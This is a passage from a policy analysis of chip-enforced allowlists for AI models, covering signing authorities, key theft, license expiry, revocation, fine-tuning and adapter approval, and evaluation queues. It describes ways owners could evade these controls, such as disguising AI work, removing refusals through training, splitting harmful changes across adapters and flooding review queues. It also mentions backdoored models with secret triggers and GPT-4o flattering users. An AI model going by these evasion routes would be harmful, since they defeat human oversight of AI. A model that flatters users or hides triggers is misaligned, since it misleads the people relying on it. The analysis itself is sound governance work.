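Data centers also use AI chips for physics, drug design and other work with no model to approve. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to handle such work.

The owner could move the work to ordinary processors, which are often much slower at it. The owner could also replace the simulation with a neural network that does the same job, but under an allowlist that network would need approval too. If the work isn't sensitive, the owner could let the verifier inspect it. The verifier could also try to classify a job as non-AI from its code or from how it moves data, but the owner could again try to disguise AI work as something else.

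Re-running samples can work here as well. Suppose a climate simulation takes 1,000 hours and saves its state every hour. The verifier picks 30 of those hours at random, starts from each saved state and checks that the program reaches the next one. This takes 3% of the original computing time. If the owner faked 100 of the hours to free the chips for something else, the chance of catching at least one is

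1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If the owner faked only one hour, the chance of catching it is 3%. For programs that examine many separate items, such as possible drugs, the verifier could repeat the analysis on a random sample of the items.

Scientists would still lose some freedom. They would have to save intermediate results, keep old versions of their code, and avoid calculations that give different results each time. Many would find this tolerable, and it is even good practice. It would disrupt their work less than waiting for a signature after each change to an equation.

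### What approved weights add to approved programs

Approving programs alone wouldn't be enough either. A narrow inference program would run the unlocked copy of a model as readily as the original, since the two differ only in their weights.

| | Any program | Only narrow, approved inference programs |
|---|---|---|
| Any weights | Any computation | Any model of a supported design |
| Only approved weights | Any computation, if the owner rewrites the loader | Approved models, with any prompt |

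Weight approval is therefore much more effective when the authority also restricts programs. The program fixes where weights can enter and what the chip does with them, so the owner cannot load the disguised model in block B. The signature on the weights then determines which models run. To use a forbidden model, the owner would have to break the hardware, find a flaw in the program, or get a bad model approved. Users could still misuse an approved model through its prompts, or connect its answers to tools on another computer.

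Companies that only serve finished models to customers could most easily accept both restrictions, because they run a few programs on many chips and don't change those programs often. A cloud company could lock the chips it uses for serving and leave others programmable for scientists and developers. The programmable chips would then be the obvious place to run a forbidden model. The verifier would have to rely on audits of those chips, which could easily miss a few servers running Kimi K3 for an afternoon.

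## Who signs approvals, who holds the keys and how approval is withdrawn

Every check described so far ends with a chip verifying a signature, so whoever holds the signing key decides what the chips run. *Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that, with computing licenses for AI agents, the governing authority is whoever holds the key that the hardware trusts. If a law let a regulator decide but the chip maker kept the key, the regulator would need the chip maker's cooperation for every approval.

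### Five possible authorities

| Signer | What its signature would attest | Whom it answers to | How others could capture or press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | These are the files it released | Owners and customers | Competitors' pace; orders from its home government |
| The chip maker | It allows the model on its chips | Shareholders | Its largest customers; the government that controls its exports |
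| A national regulator | The model passed the tests the law requires | Ministers, legislators and courts | Lobbying; political orders to refuse a rival country's models |
| Several competing certifiers | The model passed one certifier's tests | The developers who pay them | Developers can go to whichever is most lenient |
| An international body | The model meets a standard that member states agreed on | Member states | Vetoes; threats to its budget |

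Developers such as Nvidia already sign their models, and their signatures would be enough to keep altered copies off the chips. But a developer that signed approvals would be judging its own product, and governments can quickly pressure developers. One letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide in June 2026.

A chip maker could start signing approvals soonest, since it already holds the keys that sign its chips' firmware. But Nvidia also publishes its own models, so it would be deciding whether to approve its competitors' models. It would also be deciding on those of its biggest customers.

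A regulator can demand tests, and a developer can go to court if the regulator refuses to approve its model. The government could also use the list of approved models for other purposes. For example, it could leave Qwen in the queue for testing, which would ban the model without a new law.

Competing certifiers would probably be faster, and no single one could block a model. But every chip would accept every certifier's signature, so the most careless certifier would set the standard for all of them. If there were ten, each with an independent 2% chance a year of losing control of its key, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be

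1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

For limits on computing power, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes letting either a national regulator or a treaty body issue the licenses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests that a state's counterparty in the agreement could sign them. A treaty body is the natural choice for rival governments that don't trust each other's regulators, but its members could deadlock or hold up approvals to win concessions on other issues.

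A chip could combine these options by requiring the developer's signature on the files and the regulator's on the test results. The developer then couldn't skip the tests, and a corrupt official couldn't approve a file that the developer had never released.

### From the root key to the daily key

The Firefox web browser has run a signing allowlist since 2015. It refuses add-ons (small programs that extend the browser) unless Mozilla, its maker, has signed them. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) describes three levels of keys:

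1. The root key stays offline in a hardware security module, a device that signs with a key without letting anyone copy it. Every copy of Firefox contains the matching certificate, a signed statement of whose public key this is and when it is valid.
2. Every few years, the root key signs an intermediate certificate, whose key stays online for daily use.
3. For each add-on, the signing service creates a temporary certificate, signs it with the intermediate key, and uses the temporary key to sign the add-on.

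A thief who breaks into the online service can reach the intermediate key but not the root key, which Mozilla can use to replace the intermediate key. An allowlist authority could work the same way, with the root's public key built into every chip. If that public key is part of the circuits, as in the off-switch blocks, nobody could replace it after the matching secret key was stolen, so Petrie suggests separate keys for different batches of chips. With 500 approved models and 20 batches, the authority would make 10,000 signatures, which a computer can do easily.

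In May 2019 Mozilla's intermediate certificate expired. Nearly all of Firefox's more than 15,000 add-ons depended on it and stopped working as each copy of the browser made its daily check. *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) says that Mozilla had already generated a replacement and planned to deploy it, but hadn't foreseen what the expiry would do. Mozilla shipped a repair in under nine hours, and most users received it 6 to 12 hours later. Part of the delay came from good security practice. The repair needed a new certificate signed with the root key, so an engineer had to drive to where the module holding that key was stored.

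While working on the repair, Mozilla sent an update that stopped Firefox from rechecking add-ons. An allowlist authority might want a similar emergency command, but whoever could send it could switch off the allowlist on every chip. The command would have to be at least as hard to authorize as a change to the rules.

### Splitting the power to sign

Suppose five organizations each hold a key, and a chip accepts a model only with valid signatures from at least three of them. Petrie and Aarne write this check as a short program that ignores unknown signers and counts each signer only once. Threshold signing gets the same result with a single key. Each organization holds a share of the key, and any three can jointly produce one ordinary signature without assembling the whole key.

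Let each organization have an independent 2% chance a year of losing control of its key. There are ten ways to choose three organizations out of five and five ways to choose four, so the chance that at least three fail in the same year is

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.008%

That is about one in 13,000, compared with one in 50 for a single signer. Requiring more signatures makes theft less likely, but it also reduces the number of signers needed to block a model.

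| Signatures required, out of five | Chance in a year that thieves control enough keys | Refusals needed to block a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 5 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.008% | 3 |
| 4 | 0.00008% | 2 |
| 5 | 0.0000003% | 1 |

When three of five signatures are required, any three signers can block every approval by refusing to sign, because only two are left. The chip rejects the model whether they refuse because they think it is dangerous or because their governments told them to stop signing.

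The tiny percentages are also correct only if the five signers fail independently. They may well buy the same security module or run the same signing software. If a flaw in a shared product has a 0.5% chance each year of exposing all five keys, the total annual risk is slightly over 0.5%, more than sixty times the calculated figure. If all five signers are in one country, its government can also give them all the same order.

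The risk from unnoticed thefts also grows over time. If the signers keep the same keys for ten years, each key has an 18% chance of being stolen, and the chance that thieves end up with at least three is about 4.6%. Replacing all the keys every year would keep the ten-year risk of losing three below 0.1%.

Destroying keys can do as much damage as stealing them. Petrie points out that if an attacker deleted every key used to issue licenses, chips that need licenses would permanently stop working. The remedy is to keep encrypted backups in several distant places, but each backup is another copy that must be protected from theft.

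### When governments hold the keys

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a basic arrangement in which major states or blocs are the approvers for chips in FlexHEG enclosures. The factory installs their public keys in each device, and all the approvers must sign any change to the rules. Each update expires after a few months, and the device locks if the update is neither replaced nor extended. If the approvers can't agree on a new update, a majority can extend the old one.

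Requiring every approver to sign protects chip owners when signatures add restrictions, because no state can impose a rule that the others reject. It also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules are. On an allowlist, however, signatures give permission, so the same requirement would let any approver keep a rival's model off all the chips.

For operating licenses, the proposal mentions the reverse arrangement, in which any one major state's signature is enough. Chips would stop only if all of those states refused to sign. But each state could then approve its own models without asking the others, and Petrie and colleagues warn that states able to grant themselves permanent permissions could undermine the international rules. Requiring three signatures out of five would be a compromise. Petrie and Aarne also suggest different thresholds for different decisions,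 so states could require unanimity to change the rules but only three signatures to add a model.

Extending old rules creates opportunities to cheat. An approver that had found a way around the lock on its own chips could shut down everyone else's chips by refusing to extend their licenses. If an extension needed only one or two signatures, a state could publicly sign a strict new rule while secretly extending the old one and using it in some of its data centers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests requiring more signatures for an extension and having chips attest which version they run. It also suggests keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that the approver can't secretly sign two conflicting versions, though the details of that device still need research.

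In the milder licensing scheme from Baker and colleagues, the verifier only watches and doesn't need to hold a key. Applied to an allowlist, this scheme would let a government approve models for its own chips while its rival saw every approval. The rival could complain or leave the treaty, but it couldn't shut down a hospital's computers. Sabotage of the few licensing chips would still cut off the whole country, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping spares in highly secure places. Like other forms of detection, the scheme works only if the government fears its rival's reaction.

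### Withdrawing an approval

Suppose researchers find a backdoor in a model after an authority has approved it. The authority can add the model to a deny list, a signed list of withdrawn approvals. But the chip's owner controls what reaches the chip and can withhold the new list. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable way to switch something off remotely is to let its license expire. The owner can't forge the renewal needed to keep it running.

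The authority can number its lists, so that the rollback protection that blocks old firmware also blocks old lists. If the March list is number 41, a chip that has loaded it will never accept number 40 again. But a chip that has not received number 41 will still be using number 40. Petrie and Aarne deal with this problem for firmware by putting a minimum version number in every license. When the old license runs out, the owner can get a new one only if the chip uses version 41 or later.

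With a 30-day license, a chip that renewed just before revocation can run the model for up to 30 more days. For each license length, the table compares this delay with the longest outage through which a chip can keep running the model, if owners renew halfway through the license.

| License length | Longest a revoked model can keep running | Outage that every chip can survive | Renewals per chip each year |
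|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | About 8 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | About 24 |
| 3 days | 3 days | 36 hours | About 243 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 17,520 |

Mozilla's repair took up to 21 hours to reach most users. Chips with three-day licenses would have kept running through an outage of that length, but all chips with one-hour licenses would have gone idle.

Short licenses also make threats more effective. If a government's refusal to renew takes effect in 30 minutes, the other side may have to give in, whereas 45 days would give it time to negotiate or find another signer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests short licenses at first, such as a month, while engineers are still finding bugs, and longer ones once the firmware is stable.

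Chips could also fall back on a permanent list of safe models when a license lapses, as Petrie and colleagues suggest. A hospital could then keep running its models during a dispute, and many chips that only serve finished models might never need a license. But nobody could withdraw a permanent approval, even if a model proved dangerous years later. Petrie and colleagues would also always allow any computation on small clusters. That exception makes sense for agreements about frontier development, but it would defeat an allowlist meant to stop criminals, since gpt-oss-120b runs on a single chip.

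### Chips that are never online

Some data centers keep their computers off the internet for security. Staff can still bring in licenses on a memory stick, or through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction.

A license issued in response to a nonce from the chip also requires data to leave the data center. Petrie estimates the nonces at about 10 kilobytes and accepts that operators of isolated data centers may worry about secrets being hidden in the nonces. A license with a fixed expiry date needs no outgoing message, but the chip needs a clock that its owner can't turn back. The chip could count its working cycles instead, but Petrie and Aarne point out that the owner could leave it idle to save up time, and under an allowlist the owner could use that time to run a revoked model.

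Expiring licenses also help with chips that go missing. A government might claim that a shipment was lost at sea when it is in a secret data center. If the authority stops issuing licenses for those chips, they will stop working when their current licenses expire, wherever they are, unless someone bypasses their locks.

### Revoking by mistake

Revoking a popular model would affect every company that depends on it, so the authority needs a way to act on weak evidence without doing too much harm. OpenAI faced a similar decision in 2026, after attackers compromised Axios, a widely used programming library, and may have obtained the certificate that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps. OpenAI's *Axios developer tool compromise* reports that the company found no evidence of misuse. It stopped new software from passing Apple's checks with the old certificate, but left existing apps unaffected until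 May 8. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate* (2026) says this gave users 30 days to update. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* describes another attack that soon forced the company to replace its certificates again, with full revocation set for June 12.

An authority could likewise block new installations of a suspect model immediately and give existing users 30 days to switch or appeal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a license can name a particular chip, so the authority could make an exception for a hospital and let it keep a model longer than everyone else. A backdoor that attackers were already using would justify skipping the 30-day delay, but somebody would have to decide which cases are that serious. Users who wanted exceptions would also have a reason to lobby the authority.

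### Two thefts of signing power

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, including the Dutch government's. In 2011 an intruder broke into its network and issued at least 531 false certificates. DigiNotar noticed in July and revoked the ones it found, but missed one for Google's websites. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports that in August somebody used that certificate to intercept the connections of about 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran.

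DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, as experts recommend. Once an employee had activated a key with a smartcard, though, the intruder could have the module sign false certificates without copying the key. The smartcard for one group of keys had reportedly been in a vault the whole time, which would have kept the intruder from using those keys. A module can protect an allowlist's signing keys from theft but not from misuse, so somebody has to check what it is signing.

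The intruder gained control of all eight servers that managed DigiNotar's certificates. According to Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, the servers shared one administrative system, and a single weak password gave access to them all. The intruder could therefore attack DigiNotar's many nominally separate certificate authorities together.

DigiNotar also had no record of the false Google certificate, and it couldn't revoke certificates it didn't know about. When a browser checked whether a certificate was still valid, DigiNotar's server normally returned "good" for any serial number that wasn't on its list of revoked certificates. On September 1, DigiNotar in effect replaced this deny list with an allowlist by having the server return "revoked" for every serial number missing from the company's records.

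Even that wasn't enough, because the intruder could have made false certificates with the same serial numbers as real ones. The only safe course was to stop trusting DigiNotar altogether. Microsoft prepared an update that did so, but delayed it in the Netherlands for a week at the Dutch government's request (Forstrom, 2011, *More on Microsoft’s response to the DigiNotar compromise*). The government needed the time to replace its own certificates. A national authority that had signed every model in the country would be even harder to abandon, which is a reason to have a second authority ready before anything goes wrong.

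Nvidia's case shows how exceptions can undo an expiry date. In 2022 a group called Lapsus$ leaked files stolen from the company, including two certificates for signing software. They had been valid from 2011 to 2014 and from 2015 to 2018, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*, but Windows still accepted expired certificates for drivers. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that only certificates issued after July 29, 2015 needed a trusted timestamp to remain usable. Criminals were signing malware with Nvidia's certificates within days, and Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* mentions an attack that used a driver signed with one.

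The authority running an allowlist would face the same temptation. Owners of old chips would ask it to keep accepting old approvals, and each exception would keep a stolen key usable for longer. The theft also matters when choosing who signs approvals, because Nvidia would most likely hold the keys if chip makers did the signing.

### Public logs

A transparency log is a public record that its operator can add to but not secretly edit. It can use a hash tree like the one for a model's weights, so that changing an old entry would change the root. If chips accepted a model only with proof that its approval was in the log, an intruder who misused the signing key would have to log the false approval publicly before any chip accepted it. A similar requirement for web certificates would have made DigiNotar's false certificates visible from the first day.

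A public log of approvals exposes improper ones only if someone checks it. Websites' certificates already go into public logs, yet between February 2024 and August 2025 a company called Fina issued twelve certificates without Cloudflare's permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses for one of its public services. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says that Cloudflare learned of them from outsiders and has no evidence of misuse. iTNews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* reports that Cloudflare had been monitoring the logs, but they had too many entries to review by hand, and it had not turned on alerts for all its domains because they produced many irrelevant warnings. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing.

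An allowlist would have far fewer entries than the web, perhaps thousands instead of billions, so developers and rival governments could realistically check each one. They would also have to compare copies of the log's root, in case the operator showed one version to the chips and another to the public.

A log works less well for secret models. The entry could be just a hash, which would reveal that a government had approved a model but not what the model was. A military that wanted to hide even the number of its models would need an exemption from the log, and its rivals couldn't tell what else was running under that exemption.

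## Approving fine-tuned models and new training

Whoever holds the key, a signature covers one fixed set of weights, and training changes the weights at every step. The training program works out how the model's error would respond to a small change in each weight. This number is the gradient, g. The program then moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − η × g

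The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If the old weight is 0.98, the gradient is 2 and η is 0.01, the new weight is 0.96, and the file has a new hash.

A run of a million steps therefore produces a million versions of the model, none of them on the list. The authority can't sign them in advance, because nobody knows the weights after step 500,000 until the chips have computed them. It can't keep up during the run either, because hashing alone would take 185 days at 16 seconds per version, the time 32 processor cores needed for a 1-terabyte model in the earlier example.

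A chip that checks weights only when it loads them wouldn't detect changes made by later training. Someone could load an approved model, train away its refusals and use the result until the chip next restarted. A chip that keeps rechecking the weights, as in the SILK system, would stop after the first training step. Long training runs save copies of the weights so that they can resume after a crash, but neither kind of chip would load them.

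So a strict allowlist rules out training unless it has exceptions, and every exception is also a possible way to run an unapproved model.

### Licensing the cluster or certifying the run

The authority could license a named cluster for training, and the cluster's chips would accept unlisted weights until the license expired. Chips elsewhere would reject the finished model until the authority had tested and signed it. O'Gara and colleagues see offline licensing as a way to enforce such rules. An essay from IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes hardware that blocks training above a set amount of computation unless the owner has a license.

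A cluster that can train a model can also run it. The license couldn't forbid this, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate many answers for a program to score. A licensed cluster of 1,000 chips could run about 55 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, so its owner could use an unapproved model in-house for as long as the license lasted. MIRI's *Summary* of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests designing chips that can run models but not train them. If most data centers used such chips, fewer clusters would need a training license, but the licensed ones could still run unapproved models.

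Alternatively, the exception could depend on how the model was trained. The training chips would sign a workload certificate containing hashes of the starting weights, the training program, the data and the finished weights. If the starting weights in each certificate have the same hash as the finished weights in the previous one, a verifier can trace a model back through every round of training. O'Gara and colleagues think such certificates could cover the amount of computation, the data and the training techniques. IFP also hopes for things like proof that a developer trained a model to be safe or kept material about biological weapons out of its data.

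A certificate identifies what went into training a model but doesn't show how the model behaves. The flawed code that made GPT-4o broadly harmful when it was trained on it could have passed for ordinary programming exercises. People couldn't read all the data either. Someone reading 300 tokens a minute, day and night, would need more than 60,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens, so software would have to screen the data, and it would miss things. Baker and colleagues point out more generally that proving a developer followed a technical rule doesn't prove that the rule achieves its purpose.

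### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical devices, because manufacturers want to retrain the AI in them after approval. To address this, the FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely impact. The manufacturer then doesn't need a new application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

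The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript about the December 2024 version of the guidance, gives the example of a system that highlights possible cancers in medical images. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the system to work faster, as long as its accuracy stays above a preset level. Retraining makes it 20% faster with no measurable loss of accuracy, so the manufacturer records the change and releases it. Later the manufacturer wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, which needs a new application because the plan doesn't mention doses.

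Manufacturers also have to compare each new version with the original device, not just with the previous version, and consider the combined effect of all the changes. An allowlist would need the same rule. Suppose an approved chat model refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests, and each update is allowed to lower that rate by half a percentage point. After 20 updates the rate could fall to 89.9%, even though every update passed.

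A hospital could submit a plan for the copy fine-tuned on Portuguese and English medical texts, naming the training program, the sources of the texts and the tests the result must pass. The FDA leaves it to the manufacturer to check and document that it followed its plan. A chip could do this checking instead by running the training and the tests in a sealed environment that would sign the new weights only if they passed, but an attacker who broke into that environment could sign any weights.

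Even without a break-in, the FDA's method suits a cancer detector better than a chat model. A detector has one job, and testers can count its mistakes, so they can notice if bad data makes it miss cancers it used to find. But bad data could train the hospital's model to respond to a secret phrase, and its translations may not get any worse. The FDA advises manufacturers to list only a few specific, testable changes and to stay within the device's intended use. A general-purpose model has almost no specific intended use, so that second condition would barely limit changes to it. The approach could work for a hospital or a bank with a narrow purpose and a reputation to lose, but it offers little protection against an anonymous applicant.

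### Signing adapters

Many people could submit an adapter instead of a whole new model. The chip would keep the approved weights W₀ and load the adapter's grids B and A from a separate signed file. Hashing the adapter for a 1-terabyte model would usually take one processor core less than 5 seconds, compared with 500 seconds for the whole model. A cloud company could keep one model in memory and switch between adapters for different customers.

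A small file can make a big difference to behavior, though. An adapter can remove a model's refusals just as ordinary fine-tuning can, so it needs the same tests. It also needs a restriction on how people use it, because software can load several adapters at once and can multiply each by a strength s:

W = W₀ + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

If the authority has approved 1,000 adapters for a model, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and it has tested none of them. An attacker could split a harmful change into two adapters that each look harmless. An adapter's effect also depends on its strength, s. One that teaches a model to refuse more requests when s = 1 may make it refuse fewer when s = −1. The signature would therefore have to cover the model, the adapter and the strength together, and the inference program would have to reject every other combination.

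### Automatic tests and the length of the queue

To avoid long waits, the authority could run a quick automatic test and grant a provisional approval, perhaps for 30 days on a limited number of chips, while it examined the model more thoroughly. But a copy that behaves unsafely only when given a secret phrase would pass the quick test, and 30 days would give a criminal plenty of time to use it. People could also submit many slightly different versions of an unsafe model. If each version has a 1% chance of passing by luck, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 will pass.

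The number of models limits how thoroughly each can be tested. Hugging Face (2026) reports that its site grew to more than 2 million public models in 2025, nearly double the year before, which implies roughly a million new models a year, or about 2,740 a day. In a later report quoted by Constellation Research, the company counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen alone, with about 180 to 210 more appearing each day from January to July 2026.

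Suppose the automatic test takes an hour on a server with eight chips, each running at 40% of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The server can run about 58,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens with a 100-billion-weight model in that time. That is enough for the 3,000 dangerous requests discussed earlier and many other tests. The table compares this with a day of automatic testing and with a review by two experts who spend a week on each model.

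| Evaluation of each model | Needed for 200 Qwen derivatives a day | Needed for 2,740 models a day |
|---|---|---|
| One hour on a server | 9 servers | 115 servers |
| One day on a server | 200 servers | 2,740 servers |
| One week by two experts | 2,800 experts | About 38,000 experts |

The computing is affordable, but expert review would be a bottleneck. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, an hour's test on eight chips costs $24, so testing a million models a year would cost about $24 million. An authority with 500 experts could review 250 models a week, while 1,400 new Qwen derivatives would arrive each week. After a year the backlog would be almost 60,000 models, and a model that joined the queue then would wait more than four and a half years.

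These counts are a rough guide to demand. Many of the repositories contain quantized copies, which an approved conversion could handle, and others are experiments that nobody would pay to have approved. Researchers, who may make hundreds of versions in a week, would need a different arrangement. But the counts also leave out all the models that companies keep private.

Delays also add up across generations of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, describes sprawling family trees in which people fine-tune models that others have already fine-tuned. Under an allowlist, nobody could build on a model until their chips accepted it. A 30-day wait at each step would delay the fifth generation by 150 days.

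### Models that a company can't show

A hospital may fine-tune its model on patient records, or a bank on customer transactions. Models sometimes memorize parts of their training data, so handing over the weights could break privacy law and reveal trade secrets. IFP complains that evaluators today often need the model itself and the results still depend heavily on trust.

Confidential evaluation would let the hospital keep its weights:

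1. The hospital loads its model and the authority's test program into a sealed environment on its own server.
2. The program hashes the weights, runs the tests and records whether the model passed.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the hash, the version of the tests and the result.
4. The authority checks the statement and signs the hash.

The authority learns only the hash and the verdict. Someone might cheat by substituting a weaker, safer model in the test. To catch this, MIRI would require proof that the same weights run in the test and in deployment. An allowlist provides that proof automatically, because the chip accepts only the hash of the model that passed.

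The tests also have to stay secret, or the hospital could train its model to pass them. They would arrive encrypted, and only the sealed environment could decrypt them. This protects both sides as long as the hardware is secure, but the hospital owns the server. If it extracted the attestation key, it could sign a passing result for a model that was never tested. For the most important models, it would be safer to run the evaluation on a computer that both sides guard.

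A sealed program also can't do everything a human tester does. Experts often follow up a strange answer with unplanned questions, so they have to see the answers, which may contain the hospital's secrets. IFP proposes a three-year program costing about $30 million to build a working prototype of the necessary hardware. Chip makers would still have to turn the prototype into a product.

### Exempting small changes and small models

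The authority could shorten the queue by ignoring changes below a certain size. The European Union's AI Act seems to offer a template. It places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how the model was trained. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too. The main sign is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation.

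For the 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example, a third of the original training compute would be 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 333,000 times what fine-tuning on 10 million tokens takes. If the modifier can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models in the AI Act's highest-risk class and a third of 10²³ for the rest. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach these levels. Its *General FAQ* describes the threshold as deliberately high, so that most developers can build on existing models without extra duties.

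That threshold is a reasonable way to decide who does the paperwork, but it would be a bad exemption for an allowlist, since removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation. The consequences of falling below it also differ, because in Europe a modified model can run whether or not its maker counts as a provider. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

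The Commission treats a developer's own later versions differently, counting them as the same model from the start of the main training run onward. Developers of the highest-risk models must keep assessing the risks throughout. An allowlist authority could copy this by giving trusted developers a key to sign their own updates. The authority would then depend on each developer to notice when an update had made a model more dangerous.

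Another option is to exempt small models. The Commission usually counts a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations, roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion weights. If an allowlist exempted everything below that level, the authority would have to include the original model's training computation in every derivative's total. Otherwise a copy of Kimi K3 without its safeguards would be exempt, because removing them took little computation. But the chip can't determine a model's training history from its weights, and many existing models have no certificate that records it.

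A limit on file size is easier to check but also easier to evade, because someone could split a 100-billion-weight model into 100 files of a billion weights each and run them in sequence, passing each file's output to the next. The inference program would have to prevent this.

A limit based on capability comes closest to what the authority cares about, but the authority would have to test a model to find out whether it needed testing. It could save effort by testing only the most capable model in a family, then exempting weaker ones that nobody had trained further.

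How much an exemption matters depends on the purpose of the allowlist. O'Gara and colleagues want hardware rules to cover only the few frontier developers. An agreement between governments might require evaluating 50 models a year, which a staff of about 170 could do even if each model took 20 experts two months. If the allowlist is meant to stop criminals from using altered copies, there are too many models to evaluate, because any of the thousands of new derivatives might be such a copy.

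### What evidence could justify an approval

Hiring more staff wouldn't settle what the reviewers should look for. MIRI says that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

The most convincing evidence is that a model can't do much harm even when experts try to make it harmful. Evaluators could fine-tune the model on dangerous tasks and test how well it performs them. If it still fails, its safeguards hardly matter. But the evaluators may not have tried hard enough, and fewer models will fail these tests as models improve. The Commission similarly requires a developer who wants a model removed from the highest-risk class to show that it lacks the capabilities or otherwise poses no such risk, and doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for removal.

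Under an allowlist, the authority can rely somewhat more on a model's safeguards. MIRI notes that no existing defense can stop a determined attacker who has the weights. On a chip that won't run altered weights, the attacker would have to get around the safeguards with prompts alone, so the authority can learn more from testing the model as released than it could if the model ran on an ordinary chip.

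MIRI also mentions safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a particular use of a system is safe. Airlines, oil companies and makers of medical devices already write them. A hospital could write one for a translation model that only its own doctors use, but writing one for a model that anyone can download and use for anything is much harder.

The authority could make derivatives easier to assess by asking only whether the new model is more dangerous than the approved one it came from. The FDA takes this approach when it asks for assurance that an updated device will remain as safe and effective as the original. Running the same tests on both models is fairly cheap. But if the authority was wrong to approve the original, it will repeat the mistake with every descendant. Qwen, for example, has more than 150,000 descendants.

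### Who pays for mistakes and delays

Suppose the authority tests a million derivatives a year, of which one in 1,000 is deliberately harmful. Its test catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects 1% of the others.

| | Rejected | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful models | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 harmless models | 9,990 | 989,010 |

About 91% of the rejected models would be harmless, and their owners would have to appeal or give up. Fifty harmful models would also receive valid signatures, so every chip would run them. A stricter test would approve fewer harmful models but probably reject more than 9,990 harmless ones.

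Someone also has to pay for the reviews. At an assumed $100 an hour, a week-long review by two experts would cost $8,000. Airbnb could easily afford that for its customer support model, but a student couldn't. If the authority paid instead, a million reviews a year would cost taxpayers $8 billion.

Slow approval can make people less safe as well as poorer. Under an allowlist, OpenAI could still have withdrawn the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, because the old version would already have been signed. But if the old version had shared the flaw, users would have been left with a flawed model until the authority approved a repaired one.

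Officials have a reason to approve models slowly. If a criminal uses an approved model to rob a bank, everyone will know who signed it, but few people will hear about the useful models still awaiting approval. A deadline would counteract this. For example, a model could receive provisional approval if the authority hasn't decided within 30 days.

An attacker could exploit such a deadline by flooding the queue. At 250 reviews a week, 10,000 trivially altered models would keep the 500 experts busy for 40 weeks, and a harmful model submitted with them would probably reach the deadline unexamined. A fee for each submission would make flooding expensive, but it would also shut out students and hobbyists. The authority could instead give the deadline only to applicants who prove their identity, and it could limit how many models each of them has in the queue. A hospital could easily accept those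 terms, but people who publish models under a pseudonym would have to give up their anonymity or wait.

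## What interpretability and academic research would lose

A safety researcher may alter a model dozens of times in a week, whereas a hospital might fine-tune its model once a year. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model arrives at its answers, often change part of the computation to see what happens. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, in which the researcher inserts code between the model's steps to read or change its activations, edit its weights or train another network.

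What an allowlist would block depends on whether it covers programs as well as weights. The table assumes that researchers load models in the usual way and that approved programs offer only ordinary inference.

| Research operation | Only weights need approval | Programs need approval too |
|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | Runs | Chip refuses |
| Replacing activations | Runs | Chip refuses |
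| Removing components | Runs if the program skips them; chip refuses a smaller saved model | Chip refuses |
| Editing weights | Chip refuses | Chip refuses |
| Training small models with known flaws | Chip refuses | Chip refuses |
| Fine-tuning a model to test its safeguards | Chip refuses | Chip refuses |
| Writing new low-level programs for the chip | Runs | Chip refuses |

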